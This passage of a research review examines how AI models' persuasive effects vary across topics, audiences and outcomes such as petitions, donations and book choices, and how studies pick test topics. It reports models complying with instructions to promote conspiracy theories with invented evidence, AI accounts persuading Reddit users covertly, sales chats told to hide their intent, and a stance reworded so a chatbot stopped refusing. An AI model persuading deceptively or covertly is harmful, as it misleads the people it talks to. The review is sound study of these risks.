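The real studies also differed in many other ways. The vaccination messages came from GPT-3, several generations older than Gemini 3 Pro, and wanting to be vaccinated has little in common with preferring one invented sleeping tablet to another. Both topics belong to "health", but a persuader's result on one may be a poor predictor of its result on the other.

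The overall average is also out of date, since Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. In July 2026, a team with some of the same members used a system of AI agents to repeat the meta-analysis (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026, *AutoSynthesis*). The system combined 20 results from eight studies and found an average of 0.14 in AI's favour, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Hölbling judged that one of the eight studies didn't belong, because it measured which messages people preferred and not whether the messages persuaded them. The results varied even more than in the original meta-analysis, and again differed by domain.

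### Attitudes and actions

People can change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI persuaders that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act.

In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, participants talked to an AI model that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Those who agreed could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Only people who completed the form counted as having signed. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political, such as recycling.

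The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 4.9% of their bonus. They clicked a button to raise money for it slightly more often too, but this effect isn't statistically significant without the child poverty petition. The other effects were fairly consistent across the petitions.

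The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt to make fifteen persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between a persuader's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. In the second experiment, the same correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18.

These correlations alone are weak evidence. With fifteen persuaders, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies the range is wider. Noise in the scores also pulls correlations towards zero, as it does between topics. But noise can't fully explain the result in the second experiment, because the test for differences between strategies gave a value of 22.4, where equally effective strategies would give about 7. This implies that roughly 70% of the variation in the strategies' measured effects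 on signing was real.

The results for one strategy are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue produced some of the largest changes in opinion in both experiments, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

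How much people said they had learned followed the same pattern. Across the fifteen persuaders in the first experiment, it had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in opinion but −0.15 with signing. The correlations in the second experiment were nearly identical.

One reason may be that opinion changes and extra signatures come from different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An opponent might soften a little and still refuse to sign, whereas a supporter may need only some encouragement. A persuader who is good with opponents could therefore rank high on changing opinions and low on gaining signatures for the same petition.

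The choice of strategy made less difference to whether people signed the petition than to how much they supported it. The most effective strategy for collecting signatures added about one and a half times as many as the least effective, while the largest effect on support was more than ten times the smallest.

The fifteen persuaders in the first experiment differ in both model and prompt, and the prompts may account for most of the near-zero correlation between changing opinions and collecting signatures. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the best model for changing opinions is poor at collecting signatures. But the rankings of models on policy issues are based on opinion change, so they may not hold for signatures.

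### Raising money for one charity

AI's advantage over people does carry over from opinions to at least one kind of action. In the last of their 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The 2,888 people they tried to persuade each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation.

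The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, so they could be expected to do well. They increased donations by 6.6 points over the control group, or just under 7p per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 points. The AI's lead was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

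AI had beaten canvassers from the same firm by 5.9 points on policy opinions, making it a little less than twice as persuasive. On donations, it was more than three times as persuasive. The points measure different things, so the two leads can't be compared directly, but AI's relative advantage was clearly no smaller on donations, the canvassers' specialty.

This is consistent with the lack of correlation between opinions and signatures, because AI models can rank differently on the two outcomes and still all outperform people.

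Hackenburg and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 4.6 in this experiment, the model that had done best at changing opinions, so another model might have raised more money. Because of what they had learned from the petitions, they changed the prompt so that the model gave people concrete information about what a single donation achieves instead of general facts about the issue.

The effect on donations can also vary a lot. In the first petition experiment, AI increased donations by only 4.9% of the bonus, less than a quarter of the effect here. The models there were trying to get a signature, and the donation was secondary. The causes, the models and the size of the bonus also differed. An AI's effect on donations therefore depends heavily on what the AI is asking for. About four and a half months after the conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision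 to donate.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied which books people chose, an outcome even further from policy opinions. They let 2,012 regular ebook readers each pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and told them they would receive it. Software randomly marked as "sponsored" one in five of the books each reader saw, so a reader who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

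| How the reader found books | Chose a sponsored book |
| --- | --- |
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| AI chat that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI chat that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, with the AI told to hide its intentions | 40.7% |

The neutral chat is the best control because it differs from the persuasive chat only in the AI's goal. Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. Chen and colleagues also measured effects as a share of people rather than as points on a scale, and found effects of about 10 to 20 percentage points on most policy questions.

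This doesn't mean that AI is generally two or three times as persuasive about shopping. The sponsored books came from the results for the reader's own request, so readers might often have wanted them anyway, and few people have a firm opinion about a novel they haven't heard of. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers $1 instead of the book, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The AI changed which book people took, but the experiment detected no effect on how much they valued it.

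Salvi and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. They found no significant differences between the models within any of the groups. They conclude that the ability to persuade shoppers is common to the current generation of leading models.

The experiment is good evidence that more than one model has this ability, but only weak evidence that the models are equally good at it. About 80 readers talked to each model in the main persuasion group, so the difference between any two models has a standard error of nearly 8 points. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best and worst models were only 6 or 7 points apart on American policy issues. The bookselling experiment would usually have failed to detect a difference that small between its models.

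There is some reason to suspect that models would rank differently at selling books than at changing opinions on policy. On policy questions, the persuaders who made the most factual claims tended to change opinions the most. When selling books, the models used less analytical language about the sponsored titles than about the others. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI had expressed doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models' use of these tactics wasn't randomized. Still, a model that is the most persuasive on policy because it supplies the most facts may have no advantage when selling books. An experiment would need roughly 750 readers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two models.

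## Why the subject changes what a persuader can do

Some features of a subject make persuasion harder or easier for everyone. These mostly produce topic effects and don't change how persuaders rank. Other features help particular persuaders, and the resulting interactions between persuader and subject can reverse the ranking. These interactions are the bigger problem for the idea that some people or models are persuasive in general.

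### Room to move

If support for a policy already averages 95 out of 100, no persuader can raise that average by more than 5 points. Someone who would normally add 14 points and someone who would normally add 8 will look much the same on that policy.

In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over humans shrank from 8.7 points where initial support was low to 3.7 where it was high. Almost the same figures would result if the two groups started at 30 and 70 (invented numbers) and AI's lead were always an eighth of the remaining distance to 100. The lead would then be 70/8 = 8.75 points in the first group and 30/8 = 3.75 in the second. Under this rule, the lead shrinks as people have less room to increase their support, but AI stays ahead.

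People who opposed a policy were not especially hard to persuade. After talking to AI, 48% of those who had initially opposed the persuader's stance supported it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups with human persuaders.

These figures compare different people on the same ten issues. If the same pattern holds across topics, a popular policy should produce smaller effects and smaller leads than an unpopular one. But topics also differ in other ways, and people whose views have equal room to shift can respond very differently.

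Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, belief started at an average of 55 out of 100, so it had plenty of room to rise or fall. The AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

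Across all four experiments, the gap between arguing for and arguing against was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job" and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive American air base. The topic seems to have a large effect, though comparing the largest and smallest gaps exaggerates it. People also chose their own theories, so those who chose 9/11 may have been easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in either direction.

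### What people know and which party they support

Well-informed people have probably heard many of the facts already, so a persuader who relies on facts has less to offer them. In the British experiments, though, AI's lead over human persuaders was only about a quarter smaller among the better informed, a much smaller drop than the one for prior attitude. The size of the lead doesn't show how much knowledge reduces the effect of both AI and human persuaders.

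Giving people more new information doesn't necessarily persuade them more, either. In the first conspiracy experiment, people said the AI gave them more new information when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one (6.2 and 5.1 out of 10), but it was about equally persuasive in both directions.

Party loyalty can matter more than information. Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments on foreign policy in a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans. An elite cue is a signal from experts or politicians about what to think. For each issue, the survey randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The control group read a short description of the issue. The other three groups also read the same expert opinion, attributed to experts with no stated party, to Democratic experts or to Republican experts. Any difference between these three groups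 therefore comes from the messenger.

The table shows the change in the percentage of people who agreed with the experts, on four of the nine issues.

| Issue and expert view | Readers | Agreed without the message | No stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
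| Use the World Trade Organization more in disputes | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Reduce the military's dependence on fossil fuels | Democrats | 78% | +4 | +2 | +4 |
| | Republicans | 52% | +6 | −1 | +3 |
| Limit greenhouse gases by "cap and trade" | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |

All three messengers persuaded both parties on China's currency. On cap and trade, where the parties were already 40 points apart, only the Republican experts had a clear effect, and they moved Democrats away from their position as much as they moved Republicans toward it.

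If we average the two parties equally, polarization seems to depend mostly on the topic. The three messengers each add 16 to 20 points on China's currency and almost nothing on cap and trade, and they are never more than about five points apart on any issue in the table. The interaction between messenger and topic appears only when we look at each party separately. A campaign that wanted to persuade Republicans about cap and trade should have sent a Republican, but a test on a mixed audience would have found almost no effect from any of the three messengers.

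Guisinger and Saunders predicted that any messenger would succeed where few people already agreed with the experts and the parties held similar views. Syria fitted that description, but the largest gain in agreement there was only nine points, and the messages had almost no effect when the researchers repeated the experiment in August 2013. They suggest that people were tired of war. High initial agreement doesn't fully explain the weak results on military fuel, since nearly half of Republicans didn't already agree with the experts. Initial agreement and the gap between the parties help predict how far opinion on a topic will move, but they leave a lot unexplained.

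An AI model can also acquire a partisan reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that claims about a model's political bias made it less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions. The loss remained after accounting for whether the misconception suited the person's party, so a reputation for bias may hurt a model on many subjects. If some models had such a reputation and others didn't, their ranking by persuasiveness could depend on the audience. The British experiments on expert persuaders couldn't detect an effect of reputation, because the people being persuaded didn't know who or what they were talking to.

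### The supply of facts

AI's lead over the best human persuaders seems to come largely from how much it can write. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With those limits, the AI's lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

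Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

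This is strong evidence that the volume of text matters, because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the slow or the fast AI. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because the 13 groups also differed in other ways, and the slow AI wrote less, responded more slowly and made fewer claims, all at the same time.

The debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to four and a half. The slow AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had other strengths that the slow AI lacked.

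Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the supply of facts from topic to topic, so what this means for other subjects is an inference. AI's lead should shrink where relevant facts are few, but only if AI runs out of them before people do. The effect of claims appears to follow a logarithm, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubling adds 1.5 points:

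- On a subject with plenty of facts, AI makes 40 claims and a debater makes 5. That is three doublings, so AI leads by 4.5 points.
- On a harder subject, both make half as many claims. AI is still three doublings ahead, and its lead is still 4.5 points.
- On a subject with only ten relevant facts, AI stops at 10 and the debater still makes 5. The lead falls to 1.5 points.

In the second case, the subject lowers both persuaders' effects equally, which is purely a topic effect. In the third, it removes an advantage that only the faster persuader had.

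In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds about two shootings when facts were scarce. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants in the main analysis believed, or half believed, a conspiracy theory about the event. Each person either talked to an AI that tried to change their mind, talked to an AI about cats and dogs, or read a list of 15 facts.

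The AI reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the chat about pets. It also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. So AI can persuade people even when it has few facts to work with. In the Trump conversations, it used less evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and spent more time asking questions, urging caution while so little was known, and telling people to rely on credible sources.

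This weakens the idea that AI can't persuade without facts, but it doesn't test whether AI's lead over human persuaders shrinks when facts are scarce, because no humans tried to persuade anyone. New beliefs may also be easier to change. As Costello and colleagues point out, a shortage of facts leaves both the conspiracy theory and its critics short of evidence.

A persuader can also have many facts that are irrelevant to the decision. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts about the issue were better at changing opinions than at getting people to sign, while in the donation experiment AI succeeded with facts about what a gift achieves. Whether a subject is "factual" may therefore matter less than whether the persuader has facts relevant to the decision.

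### How well an argument suits the issue

Persuaders have favourite kinds of argument, and these work better on some subjects than others. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) tested 14 kinds, including appeals to expert authority, metaphors, comparisons with other countries and personal attacks on opponents. For each of 12 British policies, they wrote or adapted one argument of each kind in favour and one against, 336 in total.

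In June 2019, 3,317 people each saw four pairs of arguments, each pair on a different policy, and said which argument in the pair was more persuasive. From the 13,268 answers, Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated the strength of every argument with a model of this form:

$$\text{strength} = \text{policy and side} + \text{kind of argument} + \text{remainder}$$

This resembles the earlier split of a persuasion score, with kinds of argument in place of persuaders. Appeals to authority did best on average, and metaphors and personal attacks did worst, but most other kinds had similar averages. The remainders were much larger than the differences between these averages. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and for a sugar tax, but among the weakest for wider surveillance powers and for closing large shops on Boxing Day.

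The arguments' strengths varied more in the real data than in any of the researchers' 500 random shuffles of the answers, so this variation wasn't just noise. But each combination of policy, side and kind of argument had only one text, so a large remainder could mean either that the kind of argument suits the policy or that the particular text was well written.

Blumenau and Lauderdale tested whether some types of argument suit particular policies by checking whether a type that worked well for a policy also worked well against it. If country comparisons suit railways, for example, they should work for both sides. The correlation was 0.44, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.60, so the fit between policy and argument type accounts for at most a little under half of the variation in strength. The true share may be lower, because the model they describe for this check has no separate term for an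 argument type's average strength. If personal attacks failed on every policy, for example, that would also raise the correlation.

Arguments that people call persuasive may not change their minds, so the researchers ran another experiment with 6,600 new people. Some read the best arguments for a policy and the worst against it, while others read the worst for and the best against. The choice of arguments changed support for the sugar tax by 19 points, and for five other policies, including those on cannabis and fracking, by more than ten. The effects were largest on policies where the first experiment had found the widest gaps between strong and weak arguments. Someone who is good at choosing arguments would therefore have a bigger advantage on the sugar tax than on a policy where all the arguments are about equally good.

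The audience also matters. The correlation between Conservative and Labour voters' ratings of the arguments was only 0.46, compared with 0.97 between the ratings of people with high and low attention to politics.

A persuader with a fixed style should do better on some topics than others, which is an interaction between persuader and topic. One who adapts should be more consistent across topics, and the AI in the shooting experiments changed its approach depending on the evidence available. Researchers can limit how much a model adapts by telling it to rely on facts, as the information prompt did in several of the experiments on AI and policy.

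Sometimes one side of a debate has stronger arguments available. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) analysed 118 public debates between panels of experts. A statistical model that used only the speakers' language predicted the winner 66% of the time, and one that also estimated which subtopics favoured each side did so 74% of the time. In a death penalty debate, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong subtopic for abolitionists, however they present it. Human raters who didn't know the results judged 44% of the winners' subtopics to be strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. This advantage comes from the topic and goes to whoever argues the stronger side.

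### What a persuader is willing to argue

A persuader may be able to argue a stance but refuse to. Safety training can make an AI model cautious about some subjects but not others, which may partly explain Gemini's poor results on health supplements.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues show how much this can matter. In the last experiment, they instructed four leading models either to promote a conspiracy theory or to argue against it, and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models usually complied. The effect for each of these three is the number of points by which belief moved towards the side the model was assigned.

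| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Effect when promoting | Effect when arguing against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The model was clearly persuasive, so its score of −14 mostly reflects which position it would argue for.

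The other three models rank in the opposite order when they argue against a theory instead of for it. Claude leads Gemini by 7.1 points when promoting a theory and trails it by 8.2 when arguing against one. That swing is about three standard errors, though it is the largest of the three possible comparisons. Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal on immigration, which a difference in audience could explain. That explanation is less likely here, because all the participants started out unsure and the researchers assigned the sides at random. Gemini's more frequent refusals probably account for part of the swing.

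A rule requiring honesty can have a similar effect without an outright refusal. In two earlier experiments, Costello and colleagues used the standard version of GPT-4o with and without an instruction to argue accurately and truthfully.

| Instruction | Effect when promoting | Effect when arguing against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction made the model about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but made little difference when the model argued against them. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals. With the instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

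Their own figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as refusals. When the model tried to promote the theory, it kept only 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. By this estimate, a little over four of the seven points it lost came from less persuasive arguments and about three from refusals. The split is approximate because the model may have refused most often on the theories that were hardest to defend. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively, but it had fewer useful facts to choose from.

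People are poor at spotting a persuader's false claims. In the British experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. A persuader who is willing to invent facts can therefore keep arguing on a subject where an honest one runs out of material. Honesty is a small disadvantage when the evidence supports the persuader's stance and a large one when it doesn't, so an honest and a dishonest persuader of equal skill could be equally persuasive on one stance and far apart on the other.

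The following table sets out the kind of variance that each cause produces.

| Cause | Kind of variance | Who gains or loses | Can it reverse a ranking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little room to move | Mostly a topic effect | Everyone loses, and the leaders lose the most points | Unlikely |
| Well-informed audience | Probably a topic effect, with some interaction | AI loses some of its lead over people | Possibly |
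| Polarized audience | Topic effect for a mixed audience, interaction within one party | Persuaders from the listener's own party gain | Yes, within one party |
| Few relevant facts | Probably both | Fast persuaders lose their advantage (an inference) | Possibly |
| Fit between rhetoric and issue | Interaction | Persuaders gain if their style suits the issue | Yes |
| One side has better material | Topic effect tied to the stance | Everyone who argues that side gains | Only if persuaders argue different sides |
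| Refusal to argue a stance | Interaction | Persuaders who refuse lose | Yes |
| Commitment to accuracy | Interaction tied to the stance | Honest persuaders lose where the evidence is against them | Yes |

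## How test topics are chosen, and how the choice shapes the result

Researchers usually test persuaders on topics where the obstacles described in the previous section are weak. Participants have room to shift their views, relevant facts are plentiful, and few people's identities are at stake. There are good reasons to choose such topics, but the choice can raise the average persuasive effect and make persuaders look more consistent than they are.

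### What researchers look for

Some researchers choose topics on which messages have already been shown to change opinions. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared short messages by 24 AI models on ten American policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college. All ten came from an earlier study, which had taken them from ISideWith.com, a website that collects popular political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues kept stances on which the earlier messages had measurably changed people's opinions. They also required moderate average support among both Democrats and Republicans, so that opinions had room to move up or down the scale. Finally, they wanted a mix of liberal and conservative positions and of more and less polarized topics.

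Hackenburg and colleagues again required moderate support for the first ten British stances in their 2025 experiments, but they did not require evidence that people's views on them could be changed. They took the stances from YouGov polls and looked for varied policy areas and a balance of left and right. Five of the ten contain an "even if" clause. One of these is that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. These clauses probably help keep opinion divided, since more people would support the goal if it cost nothing.

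They built their much larger second set in four steps:

1. They collected all 611 issue topics on YouGov's website.
2. GPT-4o removed topics that had no bearing on current British politics, made sense only in Britain, or referred to individual people. This left 384.
3. The researchers named 15 areas central to British politics, such as healthcare and defence. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances for each, which gave 15 × 6 × 4 = 360.
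4. The researchers read through all 744 candidates and dropped any that were irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkwardly worded. This left 697, or 707 with the original ten.

None of these steps tested how divided opinion was or how much people's views could change, so this is the least screened of the large topic sets. But GPT-4o wrote about half of the candidates, so the set still isn't a random sample from a defined population of topics. About 49% of the final stances lean Labour and 31% lean Conservative, although GPT-4o wrote equal numbers of liberal and conservative ones.

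Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instead avoided familiar controversies in its 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It picked 28 emerging policy topics, such as the ethics of space exploration and the regulation of emotional AI companions, with a claim for and a claim against on each. The researchers expected opinions on these topics to be more malleable because there had been less public debate about them. This is plausible, but they did not test polarized topics for comparison.

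Anthropic also tested settled facts, as a control for inattention and random drift. Some participants read an AI model's argument against an indisputable claim, such as that water freezes at 0°C, and their agreement with the claim barely changed. This is a weak control for the other topics, because people who have never thought about the ethics of space exploration may give two different answers without having been persuaded, which won't happen with a fact they already know. A better control would ask people about space exploration twice, with no argument in between.

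In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately added topics that people care about. They kept six petitions from the first experiment, two of which were already on prominent issues, and used polling on the country's most important problems to choose the topics of two new ones. As a result, half of the eight petitions were on prominent issues.

Researchers can also draw topics from an existing list. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) covers raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food, chosen partly with the help of a monitor that tracks disputed health claims. Its health topics are all public disputes about food or water, so the results may be a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade someone to stop taking a prescribed drug.

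*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses twelve topics from past Deliberative Polls, events at which ordinary citizens rate policy proposals before and after discussing them at length. Using a list made for another purpose prevents researchers from picking topics that suit their AI models. But six of the twelve topics concern how AI chatbots interact with people, so using any chatbot might change a participant's opinion. The researchers give this as a reason for including a control group.

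### Topics that the persuadees supply

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, the people being persuaded choose the topics by posting opinions they are at least nominally willing to give up.

The field experiment *Can AI Change Your View?* used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling the posters. Between 9% and 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the version of the AI, compared with 3% of human comments. The posters' openness presumably raised both rates, so neither predicts how often a persuader would succeed with people who never asked for an argument, though this doesn't make the comparison between AI and people unfair.

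The researchers then used an AI model to remove posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the persuading models might not have had it. This leaves out breaking news, where a persuader has few facts to use. The researchers also discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left only 478. Posters who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the AI's success rate. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletions were equally common for every version of the AI, its success rates would still have been about 4% to 8%.

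Costello and colleagues screened for doubt explicitly when they had people name a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about.

### Good reasons to screen

Screening for topics on which people's opinions move makes experiments more sensitive. Suppose a warning label halves a chatbot's effect. On topics where the chatbot moves people by 12 points, researchers have to detect a difference of six points. On topics where it moves people by four, they have to detect a difference of two, which takes nine times as many participants. If the first experiment needs 1,500 people, the second needs 13,500, which few teams can pay for. Using topics on which support is already near 100% would be even more wasteful.

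Ethics also affects the choice of topic, because a successful persuasion experiment changes participants' opinions, at least for a while. Anthropic points out that testing AI disinformation campaigns on the public would risk real harm. For similar reasons, a researcher may prefer to change someone's mind about high-speed rail than about whether to take their medicine. Google DeepMind's researchers partly avoided this problem by inventing the funds and supplements in their experiments.

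Researchers who compare AI with people may also want topics that give the people a fair chance. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, an earlier version of the study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports that the elite debaters chose the ten stances by discussing the options and voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. For the donation experiment, the researchers picked Save the Children because it was the cause the canvassers were best equipped to raise money for.

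Winning on topics its opponents chose is more impressive for an AI than winning on topics it chose itself. But competitive debaters train to produce evidence quickly, so they may have voted for stances with plenty of evidence behind them, which would also suit the AI. If the canvassers had voted, they might have chosen topics that depend more on sympathy or personal experience.

### What the screens leave out

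Each criterion excludes certain kinds of topic, often as a side effect.

| Criterion | What it tends to leave out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate average support | Settled facts and matters of consensus | Whether smoking causes cancer |
| Weak or unformed opinions | Beliefs bound up with identity | Whether God exists |
| A place in national opinion polls | Private decisions | Whether to leave a job |
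| Relevance to current debate | Obscure or local matters | Where to put a village bus stop |
| The persuadee's own invitation | Views that people don't want to reconsider | Loyalty to a political party |
| A large effect in earlier tests | Topics on which earlier persuaders failed | Any of the above |

Excluding topics on which people already agree raises the average effect, because opinions on them have little room to shift, but excluding obscure topics may lower it, because people who have never thought about a question are probably easier to persuade.

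Screening stances for moderate support seems to have made little difference to the average in the 2025 experiments, where three models were about as persuasive on the ten screened stances as on the 697 others. But both sets consist of policy questions that were being debated in British politics, so the comparison can't show what would happen with settled facts or private decisions.

Moderate average support also doesn't mean that individuals have moderate opinions. An average of 50 could mean that everyone is at 50, or that half the people are at 0 and half at 100. The 2024 study partly guards against this by looking at Democrats and Republicans separately. A topic that all Democrats support and all Republicans oppose would have a moderate overall average but would fail that test. The screen therefore excludes the most partisan topics, on which a persuader's own party is likely to matter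 most.

### Choosing topics by their past effects

Selecting topics that have produced large effects before creates a further problem, because some of those effects were luck.

Suppose a team has tested a persuader on several hundred topics. The measured effects average 9 points and have a standard deviation of 3. The team keeps the top third for its next experiment. If the measured effects follow a bell curve, the top third lies on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean:

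$$9 + 1.09 \times 3 \approx 12.3$$

Now suppose that half of the observed variance is noise. Some topics are in the top third because people really are easy to move on them, and others because the persuader happened to get easily persuaded people. On a retest with new people, the luck disappears, and only half of the lead remains:

$$9 + 0.5 \times 1.09 \times 3 \approx 10.6$$

A team that quoted the original scores would overstate the effect on its chosen topics by about 1.6 points. Retesting those topics in a new experiment corrects this error, and the retest result of 10.6 is accurate for them. It is still 1.6 points too high as an estimate for all the topics in the pool, because the team chose topics on which opinions are easier to change.

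The selection also makes the persuader look a little more consistent across topics than it is. In this example, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across the whole pool but only 1.7 among the topics the team keeps.

The assumed noise is realistic. If single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, about 90 conversations per topic would produce this much noise. The 2025 experiments had roughly 100 persuasive conversations for each of the 697 stances, including a second round in the first experiment.

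Past effects also depend on who did the persuading. A topic may have scored well because it suited the original persuader, and it may not suit a new one. In the 2024 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues selected topics on which human-written messages had worked, then used ten of those messages as the human benchmark for the AI models. If some of the topics suited those messages in particular, the choice favoured the human side.

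### Sixty stances that had already worked

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) selected its test topics based on past effects. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policy stances. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a label explaining that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the same label plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, along with the instructions themselves. Support for the stance rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the full warning.

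The researchers wanted to know whether disclosure protects people where chatbots are persuasive, so they chose stances that had produced strong effects in the 2025 experiments:

1. They began with 688 stances from the earlier pool, divided into 15 domains.
2. They ranked the stances by their past effects, with small penalties for lopsided starting opinions and for wording that nearly duplicated another stance.
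3. In each domain, they took the best Labour-leaning stance and the best Conservative-leaning one.
4. They filled the remaining two places in each domain with the next highest stances, whatever their political leaning.

The 60 selected stances had adjusted effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. Because each domain had exactly four places, 21 of them ranked outside the top 60 overall. The lowest was 235th, at the 66th percentile of the pool.

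The topics also had to be ones the chatbot would argue for. In five of ten trial runs, it refused to campaign for a flat tax rate "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed the ending to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", and the chatbot then complied in all ten runs. The softer wording may also be easier for people to accept, so the new result isn't an exact retest of the original stance.

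The study can't show whether the 60 stances fell back towards the average, as in the invented example, because it had no group that chatted about something neutral. The 12.6 points are therefore a change between two ratings, not a persuasive effect as defined earlier. The chatbot was also newer than any model in the 2025 experiments, so a stronger persuader could have hidden a decline.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their findings apply only to issues on which AI persuasion occurs. They ran two exploratory checks on whether their choice of topics mattered.

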